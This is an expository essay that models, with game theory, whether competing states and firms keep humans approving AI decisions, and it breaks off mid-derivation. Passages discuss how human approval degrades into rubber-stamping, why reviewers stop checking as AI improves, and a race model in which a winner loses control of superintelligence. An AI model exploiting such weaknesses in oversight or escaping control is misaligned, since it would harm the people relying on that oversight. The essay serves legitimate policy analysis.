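# Keeping Humans in the Loop as a Game: Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Evolutionary Stability

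## The choice between human approval and full automation, written as a game

A person is "in the loop" of an automated system when the system cannot carry out a consequential decision until that person approves it. Firms, armed forces and AI developers can keep or remove this person, and the value of either choice depends partly on what their rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent decisions, helps answer whether rivals can all keep humans in the loop or whether each will find it advantageous to remove them.

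*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, describes a defence minister whose laboratories already fly prototype drones that can detect and kill without human confirmation. The minister's state and its rival can each accept verifiable limits or accelerate development. If both accept limits, they keep rough military parity and run a smaller risk of accidental escalation. The best outcome for either state is to accelerate alone, which gives it a decisive edge, and the worst is to accept limits while its rival accelerates, which leaves it outmatched in the air. If both accelerate, they pay for an arms race and live with the danger of misfires, which is worse for each than joint limits but better than holding back alone. Two software companies deciding whether an engineer must confirm what an AI does to their systems face the same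 kind of choice with lower stakes.

Governments and companies are already making both choices. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, the first civilian deaths from such a drone that Ukraine has documented. A month later Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, changed the default in its coding tool so that an automated check, instead of the user, allows or blocks each action, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On the side of human approval, the United States and China stated jointly in 2024 that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI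 warfare's risks* (2026).

### Where human approval ends

From here on, restraint means requiring a human to approve consequential decisions before they take effect. Full automation means letting AI decide and act without that approval, and an automator is an actor that has chosen full automation.

Human approval and full automation both appear on a scale of ten levels of automation from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. The aviation safety site SKYbrary reprints a version of the scale. At level one the human does everything. At level two the computer suggests many ways to do the task, at level three it ranks them by priority, and at level four it recommends one. At level five it carries out its recommendation "when and if the human approves". At level six the human has only a limited time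 to veto, and above that the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, if at all. At level ten it ignores the human.

Restraint therefore covers levels one to five. It excludes level six, where a person monitors the system and can veto its actions, because the system goes ahead unless that person objects, and a tired or overloaded supervisor usually doesn't. Wilmes and van Waas (2024), in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, draw the line in the same place. They treat a cap at level five as broadly consistent with "meaningful human control", a standard phrase in debates about autonomous weapons.

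Newer classifications draw much the same distinctions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action, from one on the loop, who merely doesn't veto it, and one off the loop, who hears about it later. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels named after the user's role. The fourth is the approver, who signs off on consequential actions and otherwise leaves the software alone, and the fifth is the observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

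A choice between two moves simplifies all this, and the scale was already a simplification. Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single line from human control to computer control hides the possibility of having a great deal of both, and proposes two separate dimensions. Real cases are also hard to classify. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the Zaporizhzhia weapon fully autonomous, yet in The Insider's account human operators had directed the aircraft before it struck. With the coding tool, the classification depends on which decision one regards as consequential. Users no longer approve each command, but at some of the companies that Anthropic describes, engineers still review the finished code. Those companies are automators if the consequential step is running a command, but not if it is putting code into the product. Anyone who applies the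 games below must therefore first specify which decision is being modeled.

A human approver may also approve everything. Feng and colleagues list such "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of their fourth level. Anthropic reports that its users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a request midway through the session asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate fell to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. An organisation with approvers like these meets the definition of restraint and spends time and wages on approvals, but gets little protection.

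### Approval, jobs and stronger AI

Removing human approval is different from replacing workers. An insurer can hand the work of a hundred claims handlers to software and still have a manager sign off every rejected claim. That counts as restraint, even though most of the jobs are gone. If a delivery company keeps all its drivers but lets software alone decide which of them to dismiss, that is full automation of a consequential decision. Saved wages still affect how much a company gains by automating.

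Removing human approval is also different from racing to build stronger AI. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable system has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on simple tasks. A state could therefore lead the world in military AI and still require an officer to approve every strike. The minister's dilemma in *GT-HarmBench* combines the two choices, since "accelerate" covers both building and deploying the drones quickly and letting them fire without approval. Much of the theory of AI races concerns how fast or how carefully to build. Its mathematics applies to human approval only where the payoffs have the same structure, which must be checked in each case.

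### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

In the simplest version, two players each choose once whether to restrain or to automate, without knowing what the other will do. Four letters stand for one player's payoff: R if both restrain, S if it restrains alone, T if it automates alone, and P if both automate. The letters abbreviate reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment, the names used in the prisoner's dilemma. A payoff sums up everything the player cares about, such as profit, security or a clear conscience. The game is symmetric if both players face the same four numbers. Real rivals are rarely so alike, and Cobben and colleagues concede that games of this type also leave out repeated dealings, private information and third parties.

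A dominant strategy gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes it as one in which all strategies are best responses to each other. Let u(a, b) be the payoff to a player who chooses a against a rival who chooses b. In a symmetric game, the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium if u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) for every alternative a′, and u(b, a) ≥ u(b′, a) for every alternative b′. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

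With two moves, the whole test comes down to two subtractions. T − R is the gain from automating alone: what an actor gets by automating while its rival restrains. P − S is the gain from matching: what it gets by automating once its rival has. Leaving ties aside:

- If T − R is negative, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because neither side profits from leaving it.
- If P − S is positive, mutual automation is an equilibrium, because a side that went back to human approval would lose by it.
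- If T − R is positive and P − S negative, the equilibria are lopsided, with one automator and one actor that restrains.

Automating is dominant when both differences are positive, and restraint is dominant when both are negative. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) sorts games by the same two quantities and treats them as separate dilemmas, one of greed (the temptation to exploit a cooperator) and one of fear (the loss from cooperating with a defector). A separate comparison, between R and P, determines whether the players prefer mutual restraint or mutual automation.

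In the table, R is 4 and S is −1 for every game. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt also share P = 2, so they differ only in T.

| Game | T − R | P − S | R against P | Equilibria without randomising | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | +2 | +3 | R > P | Both automate | R=4, S=−1, T=6, P=2 |
| Stag hunt | −1 | +3 | R > P | Both restrain; both automate | R=4, S=−1, T=3, P=2 |
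| Chicken | +2 | −1 | R > P | One automates, the other restrains | R=4, S=−1, T=6, P=−2 |
| Deadlock | +2 | +6 | P > R | Both automate | R=4, S=−1, T=6, P=5 |
| Harmony | −1 | −1 | R > P | Both restrain | R=4, S=−1, T=3, P=−2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an actor facing a restrained rival gets 6 by automating and 4 by restraining. If the rival automates, the actor gets 2 by automating and −1 by restraining. Automating is better in both cases, so both sides automate and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both restrained. In the stag hunt, an actor that automates alone gets 3, less than the 4 it gets under mutual restraint, so mutual restraint holds as long as each side expects it of the other. An actor that expects its rival to automate does better by automating as well.

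Deadlock has the same signs and the same outcome as the prisoner's dilemma, but both players prefer that outcome to mutual restraint because it gives them 5 instead of 4. Cobben and colleagues note that mutual defection is then the efficient result as well as the only equilibrium, so there is no dilemma to solve. Two firms that both drop their human approvers may be in either game, and an observer can't tell which from their behaviour alone. In Harmony, the opposite case, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, so no treaty or regulator is needed to maintain it.

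In chicken, each side wants to be the only automator but would rather restrain than have both automate. The game has two equilibria in which only one side automates and a third in which both randomise. Suppose the rival automates with probability q. Automating then yields 6(1 − q) − 2q on average, and restraining yields 4(1 − q) − q. The two are equal at q = 2/3. If each side automates with that probability, both automate 4 times in 9, the outcome each likes least. Slantchev works through a milder example, a crisis between two states in which each loses 5 in a war and 1 by backing down. There each side escalates with probability 1/5, and war breaks out 4% of the time. Slantchev warns that such percentages depend on the exact payoffs. Even with different numbers, two rational players can run a real risk of the outcome both most want to avoid.

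These five names do not cover all 24 possible orders of four unequal payoffs. One of the unnamed orders, S > P > R > T, reverses the prisoner's dilemma, so each actor keeps its human approvers although both would be better off if both dropped them. Swapping the names of the two moves turns each order into another, so the 24 orders form twelve pairs, which are the twelve symmetric games that Cobben and colleagues count. All of these games consider what happens when one actor changes its move. Evolutionary stability is a separate question, about whether restraint survives in a large population when a few members abandon it.

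### What feeds the payoffs

Speed is the advantage of automation that people cite most readily. Wilmes and van Waas credit autonomous systems with faster decisions and less fatigue. Critics at a hearing in Washington worried about that speed, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Anthropic finds that business users of its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes than others. However, those users chose the mode, and busier teams may have been more likely to choose it.

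Human approval adds labour costs because approvers need pay and training. In Wilmes and van Waas's simulation of an arms race, the state with stricter ethical standards needs more operators for its autonomous systems and trains them for longer.

An actor's own errors can be a reason for or against restraint. The usual example in favour is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not pass it on. Anthropic's experiment is evidence against, because the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that human testers mostly let through. Anthropic sells the tool, and the testers were not working on their own code. Still, if the result carries over to ordinary work, dropping step-by-step approval there would reduce errors and remove one of the main reasons for restraint.

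Harm to others is different because the actor that causes it may not bear the consequences. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia affect Russia's payoff only to the extent that they bring retaliation, diplomatic damage or remorse. The textbook chapter *Game Theory* describes a wider harm of this sort, a corporate race that ends with AIs making all the important economic decisions and humans unable to steer. Finally, an actor can lose its position to a faster rival, and fear of this loss makes S the minister's worst case.

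A little algebra shows why it matters who bears the cost. Let n be an actor's own net gain from automating, that is, speed and saved labour minus the cost of its own errors. Let g be the position it gains over a slower rival, f the position it loses by falling behind a faster one, and h the harm that one side's automation does to the other. Then

T = R + n + g, S = R − f − h, P = R + n − h,

and therefore

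T − R = n + g, P − S = n + f.

The harm h cancels out of both differences because an actor suffers the effects of its rival's automation whatever it does itself. The harm therefore gives neither actor a reason to hold back, though it does lower P. With n = 1, g = 1, f = 2 and h = 3, the formulas give the prisoner's dilemma in the table. If h is zero instead, P rises to 5 and S to 2, and the game becomes a deadlock, in which both actors still automate but now prefer that outcome to mutual restraint.

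The same formulas give a stag hunt when n = −2, g = 1, f = 5 and h = 0. Mutual automation again leaves each side 2 points worse off than mutual restraint, but the loss now comes from each actor's own mistakes, so each has a reason to avoid it.

Some losses arise only when both sides automate, as when two military systems escalate against each other before anyone can step in. Such losses lower P but not S. Subtracting 4 points from P turns the prisoner's dilemma into the chicken game in the table, and the stag hunt into harmony. In both new games, an actor whose rival has already automated does better by keeping human approval (−1) than by automating too (−2).

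## Prisoner's dilemma: when automating pays whatever rivals do

The argument that competition will remove humans from the loop has three premises. If an actor's rivals restrain themselves, it does better by automating than by restraining itself too (T > R). If its rivals have already automated, it still does better by automating (P > S). All actors are worse off if they all automate than if none do (R > P). Together these premises make the game a prisoner's dilemma in which automating is the dominant move.

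Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of these premises. Without T > R the game is a stag hunt, without P > S it is chicken, and without R > P it is a deadlock.

Promises do not help when automating is the dominant strategy. Suppose ten insurers meet, and each declares that it will keep a manager to sign off every rejected claim. An insurer expects to gain T − R by automating if it believes the other nine will keep their promises, and P − S if it believes they will automate. The meeting may change its beliefs about its rivals, but automating remains its best move. The insurers need not be lying, since each may sincerely prefer the outcome it is promising. An agreement can work only if it changes the payoffs, for instance through a penalty for automating.

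### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from ordinary business costs. It is about replacing workers, which is different from removing human approval, so the model needs to be explained on its own terms first.

N firms sell in one market, and each has L tasks to do. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a cost c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore takes

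ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

out of the market's total sales. The firms divide those sales equally, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of the loss and its rivals bear the rest.

Let α be the share of its tasks that a firm automates, and ᾱ the average share across all firms. If AI costs nothing to integrate, the firm's profit is

π = Π₀ + L(sα − ℓᾱ),

where Π₀ is its profit when no firm automates. A firm's own α makes up 1/N of the average, so each task it automates adds s − ℓ/N to its profit. This is positive whenever N is greater than

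N* = ℓ/s.

Full automation is the dominant strategy above that threshold, and no firm automates at or below it. A monopolist bears the whole loss itself, so it compares s with ℓ directly.

If the wage is 1, AI costs 0.8, and workers spend half their income in this market and recover 30% of lost wages, then s = 0.2, ℓ = 0.35 and N* = 1.75, so two competing firms are enough to set off automation. With ten firms, each loses 0.035 per task for every firm that automates, including itself. The table shows one firm's profit per task relative to when no firm automates.

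| Rivals that automate | Firm restrains | Firm automates | Gain from automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.165 | 0.165 |
| 4 | −0.140 | +0.025 | 0.165 |
| 9 | −0.315 | −0.150 | 0.165 |

In two-player notation, the payoffs are R = 0, T = 0.165, P = −0.15 and S = −0.315, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. When five or fewer firms automate, those firms still earn more than they did before anyone automated. Once a sixth joins, every firm earns less than it did then. Healthy profits among early adopters would therefore not be evidence against a prisoner's dilemma.

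In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, the journalist John Ganz (2026) reads the paper as a restatement in modern notation of Marx's "coercive competition", in which each firm does what it must to survive and together the firms undermine the market they all depend on.

Integrating AI usually gets harder the further a firm takes it, and Falk and Tsoukalas represent this with an extra cost of kα²/2 per task. A firm then automates until the saving on the next task no longer covers the extra cost, while firms that decided jointly would count the whole demand loss:

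α (each firm alone) = (s − ℓ/N)/k, α (jointly best) = (s − ℓ)/k.

As long as both rates lie between 0 and 1, the gap between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms and does not depend on s. With k = 1 and cheaper AI at c = 0.5, each of the ten firms automates 46.5% of its tasks, although 15% would be best for all of them. Each earns about 0.04 less per task than if none of them automated, but would earn about 0.01 more if they all automated 15%.

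Falk and Tsoukalas then test several changes that might help the firms. Falling wages reduce ℓ, because each displaced worker has less income to lose, and this narrows the gap but does not close it. Free entry often widens the gap because it adds firms. AI that produces more per task than a person also widens it, because each firm now has a further reason to automate, which is to take customers from the others. When all of them automate for this reason, no firm's market share changes. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that customers get more for their money in this version, so the wider gap does not mean that better AI makes society poorer overall.

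### Why the model cannot produce a stag hunt

The last column of the table shows that the firm gains 0.165 by automating, whether none, four or nine of its rivals have done so. The model sets both g and f in the previous section's formulas to zero, which means that a firm gains no position by moving first and loses none by moving last. Its net gain n is s − ℓ/N, and the harm h it suffers from its rivals is ℓ(N − 1)/N. Because g and f are zero, T − R equals P − S. A stag hunt requires T − R to be negative and P − S to be positive, so no choice of wages, costs or number of firms can produce one.

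Falk and Tsoukalas contrast their trap with pure coordination failures, in which firms need only agree on the better of two equilibria. The contrast is correct for their game, but it follows from their assumption that a firm's gain from automating stays the same however many rivals automate. Whether real firms face a coordination problem depends on how that gain changes as rivals automate, so the dominance result does not rule one out.

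In their version with more productive AI, the gain from automating shrinks as more rivals automate. If AI doubles output per task, the first of ten firms to automate lifts its market share from 10% to about 18%, while the last lifts its share from about 5% to 10%. This pushes the game towards chicken, whereas a stag hunt would need the gain to grow as more rivals automate.

The dilemma also ends if AI gets cheap enough. In the ten-firm example without integration costs, nobody automates if AI costs more than 0.965 per task, because the saving is less than the firm's own share of the lost sales. Between 0.65 and 0.965, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Below 0.65, the saving s exceeds the loss ℓ, and the firms jointly prefer full automation. At a cost of 0.6, each gains 0.05 per task when all automate. This game is called a deadlock, and the firms have no reason to agree to limit automation.

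Workers would be better off if all firms held back. They lose 0.7 of a wage for every automated task, whether the firms are in a dilemma or a deadlock, but they are not players, and their losses affect the firms' payoffs only through lost sales. Integration costs make the dilemma persist at lower AI prices, as the example with AI at 0.5 shows. Even so, the claim that every firm would be better off if all held back is true only for a middle range of AI prices. Below that range, the case for holding back has to rest on the effects on people outside the game.

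### Remedies inside the model

A remedy stops automation only if it changes the difference between a firm's two payoffs. The automation tax that Falk and Tsoukalas recommend changes it directly. They set the tax at ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, which is the part of the demand loss that falls on rivals. In the example the tax is 0.315, which turns a gain of 0.165 into a loss of 0.15, exactly what the firms lose jointly. Any tax above 0.165 would stop automation in the all-or-nothing case. The tax authority would need to know how much each firm automates, but unlike a competitor it can demand payroll and purchasing records. A tax in one country might also push automation abroad.

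A universal basic income does not change the difference, because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. Every payoff in the table rises equally, and the last column stays at 0.165. The income may also attract new firms and so widen the gap. Falk and Tsoukalas limit this finding to unconditional payments, since money paid only to displaced workers raises η and reduces the demand loss. The basic-income advocate Scott Santens accepts the automation tax but rejects their view of basic income. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (2026), he proposes letting firms avoid the tax by passing on AI's gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers.

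A tax on profits fails because it reduces the gain from automating without eliminating it. At a rate of 25%, the gain falls from 0.165 to 0.124. Giving workers a share of profits, which no firm would do voluntarily, works better because they spend some of it in the same market. But in the example, even giving them all the profits would only make ten firms behave like 5.5 firms, far above the threshold of 1.75.

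Falk and Tsoukalas count retraining, which raises η, as a partial remedy. In the example, once displaced workers recover more than 60% of their wages, ℓ falls below 0.2 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a deadlock. The firms automate just as much as before, but they now prefer this outcome to mutual restraint, and the workers are better off.

Voluntary agreements are the remedy that matters most for restraint, and the model leaves slightly more room for them than its summary suggests. A group of M firms that maximises its joint profit counts only M/N of the demand loss, so only an agreement among all N firms reaches the joint optimum. In the example without integration costs, a group of six would still prefer to hold back, because each member that automated would lose the group 6 × 0.035 = 0.21, just more than the saving of 0.2. The four outsiders would automate and gain 0.06 each, while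 the six would lose 0.14 each. If the group broke up and everyone automated, the six would lose 0.15 each. A contract that lapsed when any of the six withdrew could therefore survive, leaving four firms automated instead of ten. It would have to be enforceable in court, and the firms would need a way to check compliance. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that rivals could check, because how far a firm automates is an internal matter.

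### Replies since March 2026

Falk and Tsoukalas do not claim to have observed the trap. It would show up as profits falling while layoffs spread, and they say that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. They expect the problem to be worst in fragmented industries. Figures that the economist Raghuram Rajan cites in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026) seem to conflict with this. In May 2026, 20% of US firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI, compared with 37% of those with at least 250. Small firms may find AI harder to integrate, but that would still mean adoption is slowest where the incentive is strongest in the model.

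The assumption most open to criticism is that output is fixed. Each firm in the model has L tasks before and after automation, so cheaper AI can only take work away. Rajan makes the standard counter-argument that lower costs allow lower prices, higher sales and more jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) builds this into a model of a labour market where AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. In that model, cheaper AI reduces displacement because firms expand and need more staff. The extra unemployment ranges from 7.2 percentage points, when customers respond little to lower prices, to almost none when they respond strongly. The parameters are stylised, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts for a particular economy. They still imply that the size of ℓ depends on how customers respond to price, which Falk and Tsoukalas leave out.

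Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, gives another argument against lasting displacement. Even if machines are better at everything, work is divided according to opportunity cost, the value of what each worker or machine would otherwise produce, so people should specialise where their disadvantage is smallest. This is a good reason to expect displaced workers to find work, but a weaker one to expect them to earn their old wage, and the model's result requires only that they recover less than they lost. Falk and Tsoukalas cite past displacements that led to large and persistent falls in workers' earnings.

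The model may also omit something that slows automation. AI has to learn a job before it can do it, and it often learns best from the person who holds the job. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, describe how Meta installed software in April 2026 to record employees' keystrokes and screens as training data. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it, and by June Meta had scaled it back. In their model, workers can obstruct the training while still doing their jobs, so a firm that pays only wages may train AI more slowly, and adopt it less often, than would be efficient. A bonus for completing the training removes the slowdown. Buying a system that someone else has already trained would also remove it, so the slowdown would then affect the first firms to automate more than later ones.

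*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) most directly challenges the claim that automating pays whatever rivals do. It keeps the same link between wages and sales but changes how firms pay for labour and AI. Its firms, such as law practices and design studios, all already use AI. A firm can keep a team of specialists to work with the AI, which commits it to a fixed payroll but lets it charge more, partly because clients value the team's checking and accountability. Or it can let AI take over much of the team's work and pay by usage. The fixed payroll is worthwhile only if the market is large enough, so a firm's best choice depends on how other firms' choices affect the size of the market.

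An example with numbers that satisfy their conditions shows the difference. Suppose a team costs 1. After paying for AI, a firm with a team keeps 0.8 of each unit of sales, and a firm that has replaced its whole team keeps 0.4. Sales per firm are 2.7 if all the others keep their teams and 2.2 if all the others automate.

- If the others keep their teams, keeping one yields 0.8 × 2.7 − 1 = 1.16 and automating yields 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08.
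- If the others automate, keeping a team yields 0.8 × 2.2 − 1 = 0.76 and automating yields 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88.

With R = 1.16, T = 1.08, P = 0.88 and S = 0.76, the game is a stag hunt. Where automation is dominant, a tax has to be permanent, but in Banerjee and Wang's model a temporary payment from automated firms to firms with teams is enough. The payment costs the government nothing and ends once the teams are back, because keeping them is then each firm's best choice.

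They treat Falk and Tsoukalas's result as the special case in which lost wages feed back too weakly into sales. Better AI can also produce that case. Suppose an improvement lets automated firms keep 0.45 of each unit of sales instead of 0.4. T rises to 1.215 and P to 0.99, while R and S stay the same. Automating is now dominant, but all firms end up worse off than if none had automated, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Banerjee and Wang's firms can sustain restraint only while clients will pay enough for what a human team adds.

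### From replacing workers to removing approval

An insurer that replaces its claims handlers with software but keeps a manager to sign off rejected claims still counts as restraining. In the layoff trap, every firm could therefore automate every task and end up poorer while humans still approved consequential decisions. The trap would threaten that approval only if the decision to dismiss the manager were also a prisoner's dilemma.

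Lost spending cannot make removing human approval a prisoner's dilemma. When software already makes the decisions and a manager only approves them, the firm doesn't have to replace the manager and saves the whole wage w. The market loses λ(1 − η)w in sales, which cannot be more than w. With the earlier figures, the saving is 1 and the loss is 0.35. On wages and sales alone, the firms would jointly prefer to drop their approvers, so the game is a deadlock. If removing approval is a dilemma, the harm must come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is the errors an approver would have caught.

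Dropping approval becomes more tempting as AI improves, partly because of what Bastani and Cachon (2025) call the human-AI contracting paradox. When AI is reliable, its output is almost always right, so a rational reviewer who is paid for accurate results loses little by skipping the review. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

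Suppose a proper check takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches every error, and the firm pays r dollars for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. A reviewer who checks always earns r, while one who doesn't earns r with probability 1 − p, where p is the AI's error rate. Checking therefore raises the reviewer's expected pay by rp, which is worth the effort only if r is at least 1/p. That minimum is $50 per decision at an error rate of 2% and $1,000 at 0.1%.

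Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem is general. If pay is linear in accuracy and reviewers are risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More complex schemes might slow this growth, but under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the expected payment grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot be fined, which is realistic for most employees.

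According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, firms may respond by relying entirely on AI and accepting occasional failures, by delaying adoption, or by choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. Anthropic's coding testers refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones, roughly as the paradox predicts, although boredom would explain this equally well.

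The paradox becomes part of a prisoner's dilemma when errors also hurt rivals. On its own it isn't one, because a firm with no competitors would face it too. Suppose an uncaught error costs the firm that makes it $10,000 and each of nine rivals $5,000, because customers lose trust in the whole industry. The table shows the amounts per decision.

| AI error rate | Pay needed for careful review | Firm's own losses from errors without review | Gain from dropping approval | Harm from nine automated rivals | Game |
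|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $50 | $200 | −$150 | $900 | Harmony |
| 0.5% | $200 | $50 | +$150 | $225 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $10 | +$990 | $45 | Deadlock |

As AI becomes more reliable, firms must pay more to keep reviewers vigilant, and that vigilance prevents less harm. At first, the firms want approvers. As errors become rarer, each firm drops its approver but wishes the others had kept theirs. Eventually, no firm wants approvers back. Yet even at the lowest error rate, the check takes only $1 of effort and prevents $55 of harm across the ten firms. Most of the $1,000 is a premium the firm pays the reviewer because it cannot see whether the reviewer checked anything.

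A firm might review only some decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, find that people put in less effort when the AI is confident, and that the best policy lets the AI decide those cases alone and gives the uncertain ones to humans. Also showing the humans the AI's prediction adds almost nothing. For routine work, this is a strong argument against having humans approve every decision. The policy is less reassuring where confident errors are the most dangerous. The confident cases also count as fully automated under the definition used here.

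But the firm can avoid the premium. Yin and colleagues propose that it occasionally give the reviewer a wrong AI answer on purpose and pay a bonus for catching it. If one decision in twenty is planted and the bonus is $20, careful review earns an average of $1 per decision, just enough to cover the effort, however rarely the AI fails by itself. At an error rate of 0.1%, the firm now pays a little over $1 to avoid $10 of its own losses. The game in the bottom row changes from deadlock back to harmony, and each firm keeps its reviewer without a tax or a treaty.

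Yin and colleagues apply the method to data labelling, where the firm can know the right answer to a planted case and a mistake does no damage. Reviewers must also be unable to tell planted cases from real ones, or they will save their attention for the planted ones. An insurer could probably meet these conditions. An army would find it harder, because a planted target has to look real to the officer who approves the strike, and the weapon must not fire if the officer gets it wrong.

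## Stag hunt: when mutual restraint is an equilibrium

In a stag hunt, automating alone has a lower payoff than mutual restraint (R > T), but restraint alone has a lower payoff than matching an automated rival (P > S). The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), argue that global competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In their view, part of the "stag" is that the United States and China both avoid mistakes such as an escalatory spiral or reckless use of AI in a conflict.

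By the payoff formulas given earlier, a stag hunt requires the gain from automating alone, n + g, to be negative and the gain from matching, n + f, to be positive, so

g < −n < f.

Automation must therefore be a net burden to the actor that adopts it (n is negative). The burden must be larger than g, the benefit of getting ahead of a restrained rival, but smaller than f, the harm of falling behind an automated one. This is possible only if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. That may well be true for states that mainly want to survive. It may not be true for two firms that divide a fixed market, since any customers one firm gains are lost by the other.

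Even if f and g are equal, the game can be a stag hunt when an actor faces a larger penalty for automating alone than for following a rival.

### Why automating alone may not pay

Software that acts without approval can go wrong before anyone stops it, and its owner may bear much of the damage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced AI systems, which may also overlook things people grasp intuitively. If a navy's drones fire without approval, a forged signal could make them attack its own ships. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast in AI development in general isn't clearly good even for an actor that cares only about itself.

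Others can also punish an actor that automates alone. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (R = 4, S = −1, T = 6, P = 2), a penalty of 3 on a lone automator cuts T to 3 and turns the game into a stag hunt. This assumes that nobody imposes the penalty when both sides automate, so P stays at 2. A penalty of more than 3 that applied whether or not the rival also automated would make restraint dominant.

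Proposals for such penalties so far concern the building of AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States to be ready to restrict trade to secure a mutual deal on the pace of development. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect capable states to threaten sabotage against any AI project they regard as an imminent threat to their survival. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the forms this could take, from cyberattacks on data centres to strikes on their power supply. But sabotage can also leave both sides worse off. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the two powers in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation yields the most growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

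Customers can punish a firm that automates by leaving, but this creates a stag hunt only if a firm still gains by automating once its rival has. Suppose an insurer saves 2 by no longer having a manager sign off rejected claims, but loses customers worth 3 to a rival that still does. Automating alone costs it 1. If the rival automates first, customers worth 3 might move to the insurer that kept its managers. Matching the rival would then save 2 but lose 3, so restraint would be dominant. The game is a stag hunt if customers have by then come to regard automated decisions as normal and choose on price, because the insurer that keeps its managers attracts nobody and forgoes the saving of 2.

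### The risk of losing control

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay by a philosophy teacher, derives a stag hunt from the risk of losing control. Each player chooses either to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or to pause. The mathematics is easiest to follow in that setting, so this section starts there and then applies it to human approval.

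Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control. The loser, whom the winner then dominates, gets −W. With probability q the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides get −D. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the prize and the loss cancel out on average. The four payoffs are

R = 0,
T = (1 − q)W − qD,
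S = −(1 − q)W − qD,
P = −qD,

and the two differences that decide the game are

T − R = W − q(W + D), P − S = (1 − q)W.

The gain from matching is positive for every q below 1. A side whose rival is already building faces the same chance of disaster whatever it does, and it would rather have an even chance of winning than none. The gain from building alone falls as q rises and reaches zero at

q* = W/(W + D).

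The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt above q*, because a lone builder's expected loss from losing control is then greater than its expected gain.

The threshold q* depends only on how bad disaster is compared with how good victory is. If they are equally large, q* is 50%. If disaster is 9 times as bad as victory is good, q* is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, q* is 1%. The essay calls a ratio of 9 conservative, since disaster means a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. A commenter replied that individual leaders may value victory much more highly than this ratio implies, because superintelligence might save them from ageing and death. Rivals may also disagree about q, in which case they are playing different games.

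### How confident each side must be

Above q*, an actor should restrain only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then yields pR + (1 − p)S on average, and automating yields pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

p ≥ (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)].

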